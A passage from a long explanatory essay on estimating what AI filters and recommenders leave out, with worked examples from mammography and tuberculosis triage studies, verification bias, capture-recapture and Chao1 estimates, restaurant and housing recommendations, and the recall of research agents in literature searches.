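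*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses a moral argument that doesn't require the rejections to be mistaken. People whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere could reasonably object to the arrangement if an easily adopted alternative would exclude fewer people, not just different ones.

Sharing a filter also eliminates a source of evidence about its mistakes. A lender can sometimes learn from rejected applicants who repaid a loan elsewhere, and an employer could in principle learn from rejected candidates who did well in another job. If every lender or employer rejects the same people, those outcomes never occur.

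### Making a second search more independent

The second search needs to differ from the first in more than which company made the model, because switching companies may do little to make the search independent. In the set of 14,042 questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than two models from different companies.

A second search can use different data from the first. Theodoro's end-of-run record helped because it didn't pass through the relays that failed. Similarly, sonar could have found the Air France wreck even if both beacons had failed. A law firm whose filter reads the text of emails could search again by sender, recipient and date, which would still work for an email with garbled text.

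Other methods can also have different weaknesses. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) compared several ways to grade a passage's relevance to a query. A trained classifier was off by two or more grades on 17% of passages, usually because it gave high grades to irrelevant ones. Computer programs used as judges made fewer large errors, but without labelled examples they tended to grade relevant passages as irrelevant. The classifier could recover some passages that the programs rejected, though a reviewer would have to sort out its many false alarms. Gravitational-wave researchers run several search programs on the same data, and *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports that the programs differ in which masses of colliding objects they detect best.

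People can do the second search if they don't see the filter's decisions. They may still miss some of the same items as the filter, since a blurred scan is hard for either to read. In the Virginia trial, all 31 searchers missed the same orange dummy.

A fourth option is to change the definition of relevance for the second search. The firm could collect everything its six negotiators wrote in the week before they signed a disputed contract, instead of asking again whether each email concerns that contract. A lawyer would then pick out the emails that are relevant under the original definition, so that the two lists can be compared.

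A weak search can give a better estimate than a strong one if it is more independent of the filter. If the second search finds only 200 relevant items and the filter forwarded 180 of them, the formula gives the correct total of 1,000, whereas the strong search that found 800 gave an estimate of 923.

Testing the second search on items the filter is known to have missed can also correct the estimate. In the correlated example, the second search would catch 20% of these items. It found 20 items that the filter had missed, and if those are 20% of all the misses, the filter missed 100 items in total.

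But she needs a representative set of misses to measure that 20%. If the second search caught eight of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 36%, which puts the number of misses between about 56 and 220. To collect 40 misses, she would need to check about 36,000 randomly chosen items from the running example's discard pile. She could pool misses from audits of several collections if the filter and the kinds of items it receives have stayed much the same.

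## What follow-up shows in cancer and tuberculosis screening

In medicine, some false exclusions become known without anyone rechecking the cases the filter removed, because patients whose cancer was missed tend to fall ill and see a doctor. Researchers can then look up how the filter scored their earlier scans. This works better for breast cancer, where registries record later diagnoses, than for tuberculosis, where screening programmes often lose contact with the people they clear.

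### Cancers that appear after a clear result

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, interval cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, and their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works.

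Some interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening scans of 46 interval cancers. They judged that eight (17%) had been clearly missed, ten (22%) had shown small but significant signs, nine had shown only vague signs, and 19 (41%) had shown nothing. The radiologists knew that each woman had later developed cancer, which makes it easier to take a faint mark seriously.

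Counting interval cancers also leaves out some real misses. A missed tumour that grows slowly may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it. The number of interval cancers is therefore only a rough guide to the number of misses.

A filter's recall can look much better than it is if nobody follows up the people it clears. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, and flags 80 of the 100, so its true recall is 80%. If only flagged people get the confirming test, every known case is one that the AI flagged, and measured recall is 100%. If doctors also test some cleared people who have symptoms and find five more cases, measured recall is 80/85, or 94%. This error is called verification bias, and it is the medical version of the selective labels problem in lending and hiring.

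Breast screening has the same weakness, because women normally have a biopsy only if radiologists recall them. Waiting for interval cancers partly makes up for the missing biopsies.

### What a filter would have missed at one American centre

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) used later diagnoses to test a filter. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 old mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. Radiologists had read all of them without the filter. Doctors diagnosed cancer within 12 months of 864 of the exams.

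The researchers then simulated a filter that rules out every exam with a score of 0.20 or less, the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error by a standard formula:

| | Ruled out by the AI | Kept for radiologists | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 85,220 | 29,009 | 114,229 |
| Cancers radiologists had caught | 141 | 575 | 716 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed | 82 | 66 | 148 |
| All cancers | 223 | 641 | 864 |

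Bernstein and colleagues calculate three false omission rates from these figures:

- The gross rate counts every cancer in the discard pile. It is 223/85,220, or 0.26%.
- The net rate leaves out the 82 cancers that radiologists had missed anyway. It is 141/85,220, or 0.17%.
- The adjusted rate also gives the filter credit for cancers that radiologists might newly catch among the exams they still read. If they caught 30% of the 66 they had missed, about 20 cancers, the rate would be 121/85,220, or 0.14%.

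The net rate is the right one for judging whether the filter makes care worse, because a woman whose cancer the radiologist would also have missed is no worse off with the filter. The gross rate shows how much disease is among the cases the filter removed, which matters when deciding whether to search them again.

The 223 cancers are 26% of the total, even though all three rates sound small. Radiologists caught 716 of the 864 cancers (83%) without the filter and would catch 575 (67%) with it, unless they got better at reading the remaining exams.

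The filter would also prevent some needless recalls. Radiologists had recalled 5,803 women without cancer whose exams it ruled out, about 41 for each cancer it would newly miss. People need to know both the recalls avoided and the cancers missed to decide whether the trade-off is worth it, and they can reasonably disagree.

### Can better reading make up for the loss?

Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% purely as an illustration and state that the true rate is unknown. But it determines their second threshold, a score of 0.05, at which they estimate no net increase in missed cancers and 36% fewer exams to read. A more useful calculation is how much better radiologists would have to get for the filter to break even. Their published counts give the answer at each threshold:

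| Highest score ruled out | Exams ruled out | Caught cancers lost | Missed cancers among exams kept | Share radiologists must newly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At the 0.20 threshold, radiologists would find 75 fewer cancers than before, even if they caught every cancer in the exams they were sent. By the same counts, once this filter ruled out more than about 60% of exams, no improvement in reading could make up for the cancers it removed.

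Radiologists could be expected to improve somewhat, because they would have fewer exams to read and cancer would be more common among them, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. But at the 0.05 threshold, cancer is present in only 1.1% of the exams kept, compared with 0.76% before triage, which is a small change to produce a 23% gain. Bernstein and colleagues expect the gain to vary with the threshold, so using 30% throughout probably overstates it most at the cautious thresholds.

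Some of the missed cancers were probably also invisible. In the review of 46 interval cancers, only 39% were clear misses or had shown significant signs. If the same share applied here, catching 30% of all the missed cancers would mean catching about three quarters of the visible ones. The comparison is rough, because cancers that appear within 12 months may have been easier to see than those that take two years.

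Mirai may also be a weaker filter than one a clinic would use today. It reads only two-dimensional mammograms, while the radiologists sometimes also had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into images of thin slices. The study was meant to demonstrate a method of calculation, and its researchers do not recommend Mirai or any threshold.

### A million exams in Norway

A commercial product did much better on Norwegian records. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tested the product, Vara, on 1,017,208 exams from ten centres. Two radiologists had read each exam independently. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and another 1,812 were interval cancers, most of which appeared within two years of a clear result.

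| Exams ruled out | Screen-detected cancers lost | Interval cancers ruled out | Share of other interval cancers radiologists must newly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 1% |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 9% |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 21% |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 61% |

If the software had ruled out 70% of exams, it would have removed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists found. Overall sensitivity, counting every interval cancer as a miss, would have fallen from about 77% to about 75%. To make up the difference, radiologists would have to catch only 9% of the interval cancers among the exams they still read. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a similar result for a different Norwegian set of 30,724 tomosynthesis exams, in which a filter could cut reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers.

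But Vara would also have ruled out 34.5% of the interval cancers, making it about 19 times as likely to rule out a cancer that radiologists had missed as one they had found. Some of those missed cancers were not yet visible, and others were presumably hard for both Vara and the radiologists to detect. This kind of correlation between two searchers' misses makes capture-recapture estimates too low. It also makes the gross false omission rate, 0.10%, about seven times the net rate of 0.015%.

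Twelve of the 107 lost cancers were not subtle. Both radiologists had independently rated each of them 3 or higher on a five-point scale of suspicion.

The software could recover some cancers too. The 1% of exams that it rated most suspicious included 147 interval cancers, and radiologists had not selected 96 of these for discussion. If radiologists had acted on all 96, they would have offset most of the 107 losses. But a high score doesn't guarantee a diagnosis. Radiologists had discussed the other 51, and 21 of those women had been called back for further tests that found no cancer. In the review of 46 interval cancers, the AI marked the right place in 35% of cases and the wrong place in 24%.

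Testing a filter only on cancers that radiologists found can make an upgrade look much better at finding cancer when it is no better at finding the cancers people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of another product. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

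### Reading every exam both ways

Old records can't show how radiologists behave when a filter is running. The Spanish AITIC trial came closer to showing this by using two methods on the same women at the same time. It included 31,301 women who had routine screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024 (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*).

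Two radiologists read every exam in the usual way. In parallel, AI software gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, exams with scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal without anyone reading them, and two radiologists read the others with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed results:

| | Standard reading | AI strategy |
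|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy found 15% more cancers with 64% less reading. It also recalled about 220 more women, a larger increase than the trial's standard allowed. A disproportionate number of the extra cancers were carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and don't always become dangerous.

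The AI alone would have called 19,917 exams normal. The standard readers found cancer in 11 of them, a false omission rate of 0.055%, or about one in 1,800. Those 11 cancers were 5.6% of all the cancers that standard reading found. Because people read these exams anyway, the 11 women did not have to wait for symptoms for their cancers to be found.

The AI strategy missed 13 other cancers that the standard readers caught. The AI had forwarded those exams to human readers, who missed the cancers. An audit of the exams the AI filtered out would not have found them.

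The increase from 198 to 228 detected cancers came from the exams that people still read, and it can hide the cancers that filtering missed. If the clinic had used AI support on the high-scoring exams but kept ordinary double reading for the rest, it would have found 239 cancers, assuming the readers performed as they did in the trial. Filtering therefore missed 11 cancers and saved 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 readings per missed cancer.

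This trial also comes closest to testing the 30% offset that Bernstein's group assumed. Among the exams kept for reading, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed and missed 13 that standard reading found. The net gain of 41 is nearly four times the number of cancers lost to the filter. However, the radiologists had AI marks to guide them and fewer exams to read, so the trial can't show how much they would gain from a shorter list alone.

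On ordinary digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, and its recall rate was 1.3 percentage points higher. On tomosynthesis, detection and recalls stayed about the same. The reading workload fell by similar amounts for both, 62% and 66%.

Nine of the 11 cancers among the discarded exams were on tomosynthesis exams. Based on how much reading fell for each exam type, the filter wrongly cleared about one tomosynthesis exam in 1,000 and one ordinary mammogram in 5,400. With only 11 cases, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but a clinic that uses tomosynthesis shouldn't rely on the combined rate for both exam types.

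Parallel reading can't reveal cancers that both strategies missed. If their misses were independent, the capture-recapture formula would give a total of about 259 cancers, seven more than the 252 they found between them. In Norway, though, there were three interval cancers for every ten found at screening. At that ratio, standard reading in Córdoba would leave about 60 interval cancers. The AI strategy would have caught some of these, and others would not yet have been visible, but seven is probably too low an estimate of the cancers both strategies missed.

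AITIC also cannot compare interval cancers between the two strategies. Once either method finds a cancer, the woman gets a diagnosis, so nobody learns whether that cancer would have appeared later under the other method.

### What a randomised trial can add

To compare later outcomes, researchers have to give different women different kinds of screening. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Half had standard double reading. For the other half, AI scored each exam and marked suspicious areas. Exams that scored 10 out of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

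At least one person read every exam in MASAI. The number of readings fell by 44%, mostly because low-scoring exams had one reader instead of two. The trial supports using AI to decide how many people read each exam, but it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring ones.

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method could plausibly have reduced interval cancers by as much as 35% or raised them by as much as 18%. This met the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but did not show a reduction.

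Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant gain. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including slow-growing ones that would not have appeared before the next round. The published percentages imply that screening found about 262 cancers in the standard group and 338 in the AI group. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, finding 338 would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and the interval cancer rate is a stricter test of whether dangerous cancers were missed.

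Later outcomes also take years to collect. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021, and according to Lund University, the two-year follow-up of all participants was complete by December 2025. Few filters stay unchanged for that long. Even then, the trial had only 175 interval cancers to compare among about 106,000 women.

A clinic that used AI to rule out exams could have radiologists read a random share of the discarded exams and could also match all of those exams against later diagnoses. Neither check would be enough alone, since in Córdoba reading a random tenth of the discarded exams would have found about one of the 11 cancers. Matching would cover every discarded exam and could reveal cancers that radiologists also miss, but only after some women had become ill.

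### Chest X-rays that the AI calls normal

A silent trial is another form of parallel reading, in which AI runs in the background without affecting care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran one for a year at five British hospital sites. The software called 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays normal. Radiologists' reports disagreed in about 750 of those cases. Experts reviewed the disagreements, set aside 412 in which language software had misclassified the report, and identified 31 clinically important misses.

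Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 X-rays, but most of those X-rays were never candidates for removal. Among the ones the AI called normal, the rate was 0.25%, or one in 400. Neither figure is a miss rate in the sense of recall, which would divide by the number of X-rays with a clinically significant finding.

The experts reviewed only cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed, so they could not find abnormalities that both had missed. The 412 labelling errors also mean that an automatic comparison of AI results with written reports would have produced far more false alarms than real misses.

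The software also called 80% of the X-rays abnormal, so using it as a filter would save at most a fifth of the reading. Other products remove far more. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies in which the share of X-rays sorted as normal ranged from 15% to 99.8%. Two of the largest show how little the false omission rate reveals on its own:

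| | Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | Screening, India |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1,309,443 | 1,012,851 |
| Abnormal X-rays | 19,632 | 3,033 |
| Abnormal X-rays called normal | 749 | 1,011 |
| False omission rate | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| Miss rate | 3.8% | 33.3% |

The two discard piles have almost the same false omission rate, but the Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Its false omission rate stayed low because abnormalities were five times rarer in its data. The review reconstructed these counts from published percentages, so they are approximate.

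Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. But only two of the 11 studies ran the AI on new X-rays as they came in, and one of the two studies with the best results was their own. They rated five of the 11 as having a high risk of bias, three of them because not every X-ray had been checked against the same standard, which can produce verification bias.

### When nobody tests the people the AI clears

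Tuberculosis programmes in poor areas often take chest X-rays in the community and use AI to decide who needs a sputum test. People with symptoms usually get the test whatever their score. An essay by dgdalisay describes how people with a low score, no symptoms and no other known risk go home without the test. According to the essay, 40,486 people in the Philippines over three years had neither a positive AI result nor symptoms and got no confirming test. It attributes the figure to Marquez, Carpio and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of chest X-ray with computer-aided detection*.

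The number of untested people doesn't show how many cases the AI missed. If 1% of them had tuberculosis, about 400 people went home with an infectious disease, but the true number could be close to zero, and nobody can tell without tests.

A project in Manila shows how verification bias affects a programme's own figures. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff chose the AI threshold. The laboratory could handle 30 referrals a day and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so the AI could refer at most 35% of them. Staff started with a threshold of 25 out of 100, raised it to 28 after two weeks because referrals exceeded the limit, and later raised it to 32.

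While the threshold was 28, the project screened 7,994 people. The AI referred 2,608 of them, and 392 of those tested positive. The other 5,386 had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms or a clinician overrode the software. Carnimeo and colleagues report a sensitivity of 96% at this threshold, but that is the share of people with positive tests whom the AI referred, and few people below the threshold were tested. If 1% of the 5,386 had undetected tuberculosis, the AI's sensitivity would be at most 88%.

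Before raising the threshold, the team examined results for people just above it. Of 473 tests on people with scores from 28 to 31, seven were positive. Raising the threshold to 32 would avoid 402 tests and miss seven of 340 known cases, which staff considered acceptable. They rejected the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340. These comparisons show how many more cases a higher threshold would miss, but not how many the existing one already missed. Among people below the threshold with scores from 24 to 27, one of 53 tests was positive, a rate of 1.9%. One case is very little evidence, but it gives no sign that tuberculosis is confined to people above the threshold.

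### What tests of cleared people have found

Researchers can measure how many cases an AI filter misses by testing people regardless of their AI score. Scott (2025) compared testing everyone in a community screening programme with testing only those the AI selected. Testing everyone had a diagnostic yield of 65%, compared with 40% to 59% for the AI-directed strategies, so those strategies missed about 9% to 38% of the cases that universal testing would have found. The AI also performed worse on people without symptoms, who are the most likely to go home untested after a low score.

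But the AI-directed strategies cost $2,207 to $3,745 for each case found and treated, compared with $4,698 for universal testing. At those rates, a programme with enough people to screen could find and treat about 210 cases per million dollars by testing everyone, and 270 to 450 by using the AI. With a fixed budget, it could therefore find more cases in total with the AI, even if it missed a larger share of the cases among the people it screened.

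*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports a study in rural South Africa that took a cheaper approach and set the threshold very low. The study screened 9,914 people and confirmed 99 cases. About 78 of the 99 had no symptoms and were tested only because of their AI score, so a programme that relied on symptoms would have missed most of the cases. But the study did not test people with both a low score and no symptoms. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* reanalysed its data with a statistical model that treats each person's true disease status as unknown. Such a model can correct for missing tests, but the correction depends on assumptions about the untested people.

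The radiologist in the South African study had called 19 of the 99 confirmed cases' X-rays normal. Innes (2024), in *Computer-aided detection for chest radiographs in active case finding*, lists four ways to combine AI with human readers. In one, people read all the X-rays the AI marks abnormal and a proportion of those it marks normal. Auditing the filter this way would catch some of the AI's mistakes, but not tuberculosis that leaves no visible mark on the X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* reports that an average of 83% of confirmed cases across 17 surveys had an abnormal X-ray. That share would be too high in any survey that tested only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, because such a survey would miss cases with neither.

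Waiting for people to fall ill is a worse way to find missed tuberculosis than testing their sputum. A person with the disease may infect others or move away before returning with symptoms, and someone who does return may have caught it after the screening. Some staff in Manila still took comfort in the idea that people with tuberculosis would eventually come back. *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* followed people without symptoms for five years after detailed scans. Of 18 who were later diagnosed, 14 had signs of active or inactive tuberculosis on their first scan. Later illness can therefore indicate disease that was detectable at screening, but it may take years to appear.

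A staff member in Manila wanted to test people below the threshold, but added that "it uses resources, so maybe not". Testing all of them would have overwhelmed the laboratory, but testing a random sample need not have. The team expected to save 402 tests by raising the threshold, and could have used them on randomly chosen people whom the AI had cleared. If all 402 had been negative, the project could have been 95% confident that at most about 40 of the 5,386 people below the earlier threshold had tuberculosis that the test would detect.

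## Shortlists drawn from options nobody has listed

The project in Manila had a record of everyone its AI cleared, which an auditor could sample. When an assistant names five restaurants, a research agent cites twenty papers or a model proposes three hypotheses, the auditor has no record of the options left out. She has to list the options herself or estimate from repeated answers how many are missing.

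### Compiling the list independently

In the Bali study from the first section, four AI assistants never recommended 85.6% of the 4,776 venues on Pitenin's list. He built the list from Google's map data. Google returns at most 20 places per request, and one request for a busy district would leave places out, so he searched the map cell by cell and split any cell that returned 20 places into four smaller ones.

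Pitenin also looked up names that the assistants had mentioned but his search had missed, which added 70 venues. The records for these 70 happened to lack opening hours, so venues that listed their hours appeared less likely to be recommended. He found the cause and disregarded the result. An auditor who adds a system's own suggestions to her list should mark where each entry came from.

The list was still incomplete. He compared it with the directory Foursquare and, using the formula for two overlapping lists, estimated a total of about 9,400 places, roughly twice his count. The places found only on Foursquare were mostly food stalls, hotel bars and other outlets outside the market he was studying. If they were all counted, the share of places the assistants never recommended would rise to over 92%.

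With a list of the whole market, an auditor can also compare the venues that were recommended with those that weren't. A venue with its own website had odds of being recommended 1.92 times those of a similar venue without one. More reviews, a listed price and more mentions elsewhere on the web were also associated with higher odds, but a better star rating was not. Rating mattered only among the recommended venues, where better-rated ones were more likely to come first.

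A likely explanation is that the assistants search the web before they answer, so if few pages mention a café, they never assess its quality. The comparison can't prove this, because a well-run café may have both a website and other advantages.

### When leaving something out is an error

Even an assistant that always named the best five venues for each need would have left out more than 98% of the market in Bali. The questions covered eight kinds of customer in two areas, or 16 needs, so it could have recommended at most 80 of the 4,776 venues.

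If a user asks for a few suggestions, leaving out an option is an error only if it is better, by her own criteria, than something on the shortlist. The Bali assistants recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, and any suitable open venue would have been a better choice. If she asks for everything that meets her criteria, leaving out any qualifying option is an error.

When there are several criteria, which option is better can depend on how the user weighs them. Suppose a shortlist includes a one-bedroom flat at $3,000 a month with a 30-minute commute. Leaving out a similar flat at $2,500 with a 25-minute commute is an error, but leaving out one at $2,500 with a 45-minute commute may not be, because some renters would pay $500 more a month to save 15 minutes.

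Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, used this kind of comparison to test housing recommendations. The study used 150 imaginary renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, Lo selected 120 real New York listings, of which 40 met all three limits and 80 broke exactly one. A language model received each renter's request with all 120 listings and picked five.

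Only 1.8% of the picks by GPT-5.6 Luna, the model tested most, broke one of the limits, compared with 67% of random picks. But for 39% of its picks, another suitable listing was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms and better on at least one of them. The best such alternative was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer to work.

The 39% includes cases where the better listing was also among the five, so it is not an omission rate. It also depends on the number of suitable listings, because a longer list is more likely to contain one that beats any given pick. The figure ranged from 18% with 20 suitable listings to 51% with about 89.

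A second experiment measured the extra rent directly. When renters said that rent mattered most, the model's picks were $646 a month cheaper than when they put commute first, so the model was responding to the stated priority. But the picks still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable listings. Telling the model to minimise rent, and to use commute only to break ties within $50, made no material difference. Claude Opus 5 did about as badly, with a gap of $593.

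The model did much better with fewer listings to compare. In this test every listing was suitable, and the instruction was to minimise rent:

| Listings shown | Answers that included the cheapest | Extra rent per month, compared with the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | $111 |
| 20 | 72% | $356 |
| 40 | 57% | $465 |
| 80 | 54% | $419 |

These losses occurred even though the model was given every listing. An assistant that also had to find the listings could lose more. Code can sort a list by rent without error, so Lo recommends using code for that step and the model to interpret the request and explain the result.

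Renters also care about things the study didn't measure, such as light and the condition of the building. Lo therefore considers the beaten picks hard to justify on the stated criteria, but not proven mistakes. The listings came from roughly the most expensive eighth of the market, so a typical renter might lose less. Adding a name associated with a racial group, or mentioning a housing voucher, made almost no difference to the picks. That result may not hold for assistants that choose which neighbourhoods to search.

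### Estimating the unseen part from repeated answers

If nobody can compile a list, an auditor can ask the same question many times and count how often each option comes up. Suppose she asks an assistant for one restaurant in 100 separate conversations, and it names 20 different restaurants:

| Times named | Restaurants | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 8 | 8 |
| Twice | 2 | 4 |
| Three times or more | 10 | 88 |
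| Total | 20 | 100 |

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next answer will name a new restaurant. It is roughly the share of answers that named a restaurant seen exactly once, here 8%. If we pick one of the 100 answers at random and treat it as the last, it would have been new only if no other answer named the same restaurant, which is true of eight answers.

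The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives the total number of restaurants the assistant might name. If f₁ restaurants came up once and f₂ came up twice, the estimated number not yet seen is

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here that is 64/4, or 16 restaurants nobody named, for a total of 36. The formula is exact on average if every restaurant has the same small chance of coming up. If each is named λ times on average, the numbers named never, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first. In practice some restaurants come up less often than others, which makes the true number higher than the estimate, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum.

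The 16 unseen restaurants share an 8% chance of coming up, so ten more answers would reveal fewer than one of them on average.

Both estimates cover only answers the assistant sometimes gives. If it relies on a guidebook that lists 36 restaurants, the auditor would get the same counts whether the city had 50 good restaurants or 5,000. If the assistant named the same restaurant all 100 times, the estimated chance of a new answer would be zero, however many good restaurants it left out.

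*Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how repeated answers can look more complete than they are. Żatuchin asked six models 50 buying questions, such as which customer-management software is best for a small business, 15 times each. Ten answers typically included 93% to 95% of the companies named across all 15. Yet for five of the models, the last answer still named a company that had not appeared before on about a fifth of the questions.

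The sixth model, Sonar, searched the web and named fewer companies. A version of Chao's estimate that counts answers instead of mentions typically put the number of unseen companies at zero. But on 32 of the 50 questions, Sonar had named at least one company only once, and this version gives zero when exactly one company appears once and none appears twice.

Comparing models revealed more. On a typical question, the six models together named 38 or 39 companies, 15 of which only one model named. The best single model typically covered only 83% of the combined list. Rewording the question can help too. For venues in Bali, rewording changed the recommendations more than repeating the same question did, though only slightly more for Claude. But neither method can reveal an option that every model always leaves out.

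The estimates also depend on accurate counts of rare names, which data cleaning can easily remove. Żatuchin's original software discarded many one-word names that appeared only once, including GoHighLevel, which one model had listed as an option. Restoring such names raised Mistral Large's typical number of companies from 31 to 38 and lowered the share found in ten answers from 94% to 90%. Żatuchin runs a company that sells this kind of audit.

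### What research agents leave out

For literature searches, the references experts chose can serve as the independent list. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the medical questions from 20 new Cochrane systematic reviews and, in July 2026, put them to three chatbots with web search. On average, a response cited 39% of the studies the reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 averaged 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 17%.

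Gemini's recall was low partly because it cited only about four studies per response, while the reviews included 22 on average. The prompt asked for primary studies but did not ask for all of them, so many of the omissions were not errors by the definition above. A patient who took the answer for a full account of the evidence would still be misled.

List length matters less in a test that Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) report in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They asked research agents for up to 20 papers on how calcium binds to a heart protein, and compared the results with the 19 papers behind a 2006 expert review. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found an average of 54% of the 19 papers over five runs, with individual runs ranging from 37% to 74%.

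Agents did worse on broader topics. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on the subjects of 72 surveys of language-model research. The best of the seven, which used OpenAI's older o3 model, found 21% of the papers that the surveys cited. Three newer agents found at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers.

The chatbots tended to miss smaller studies. In the Cochrane comparison, 114 of the 442 included studies appeared in none of the 36 responses to their question. Their median size was 97 participants, compared with 195 for the studies that the chatbots cited at least once. Larger trials usually give more precise results, but a small trial may be the only evidence on a rare condition.

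Repeating the questions would not have recovered most of these studies. Twelve GPT-5.5 responses per question together cited 303 of the 442, and adding 24 responses from the other two chatbots raised the total only to 328. Earlier research agents varied more from run to run. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) found that combining several runs roughly doubled the literature covered.

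### Experts' lists have gaps too

Some papers that an agent leaves out may not have belonged on the list. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) used a language model to rate the references in 250 computer science papers. The model rated 51% of them at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers that the best automated rankers chose for lists of the same length. People were also about 2.5 times as likely as these rankers to choose work by the citing paper's authors or their co-authors. However, the model and the rankers were given only each candidate's title and abstract, which may not show that a paper was worth citing for a method or a piece of software.

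Human search strategies also miss relevant papers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that a carefully developed keyword search of two databases missed about one in seven records already known to be relevant. Many of these records did not use the field's usual terms. An auditor should therefore have someone judge the papers that appear on only one list, whether the agent's or the experts'.

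### Where the search loses them

Many relevant documents drop out at the retrieval step, when a search tool fetches text for the model to read. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested five such tools on questions whose supporting documents were known. The best tool put 14.5% of these documents in its first five results and 48% in its first 100. The figures for a standard keyword method were 1% and 5%. An agent can search again with different words, but as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, a model can't base its answer on a passage that the tool didn't fetch. An operator who controls the document collection does have a discard pile at this step, and can sample the passages that weren't fetched.

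Following references from one paper to the next can find much more. Sahu and colleagues raised recall from below 20% to above 80% this way, but they needed about 10,000 candidates for each paper. The top 100 from their best ranker contained only 22% of the references. A better search therefore helps the reader only if the ranking step keeps what it finds.

A review can also miss a study because it can't get the full text. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated review that included five of the seven studies in a review done by people. Its search missed one of the remaining two, and it could not download the full text of the other. Better search terms might have found the missed study, but would not have solved the download problem.

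An agent may also stop too soon. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) gives the example of a request for all mRNA vaccine clinical trials that began in 2024, where the agent gets no signal that it has found the last one. *HALT* (2026) examined 511 questions on which a small search agent had stopped before covering the evidence. Making the agent continue until it had covered the evidence, where it could, raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 32%. Making it use its whole search budget did no better, at 31%.

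More capable agents also have trouble searching a collection completely. *MExAS* (2026) found that agents built on OpenAI's Codex often failed to cover the whole collection, while Claude Code could be much less efficient than a simple exhaustive search. If the collection is small enough, the operator can have a model check every document. The task then becomes ordinary filtering, and she can audit the documents the model rejected.

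### When no list is possible

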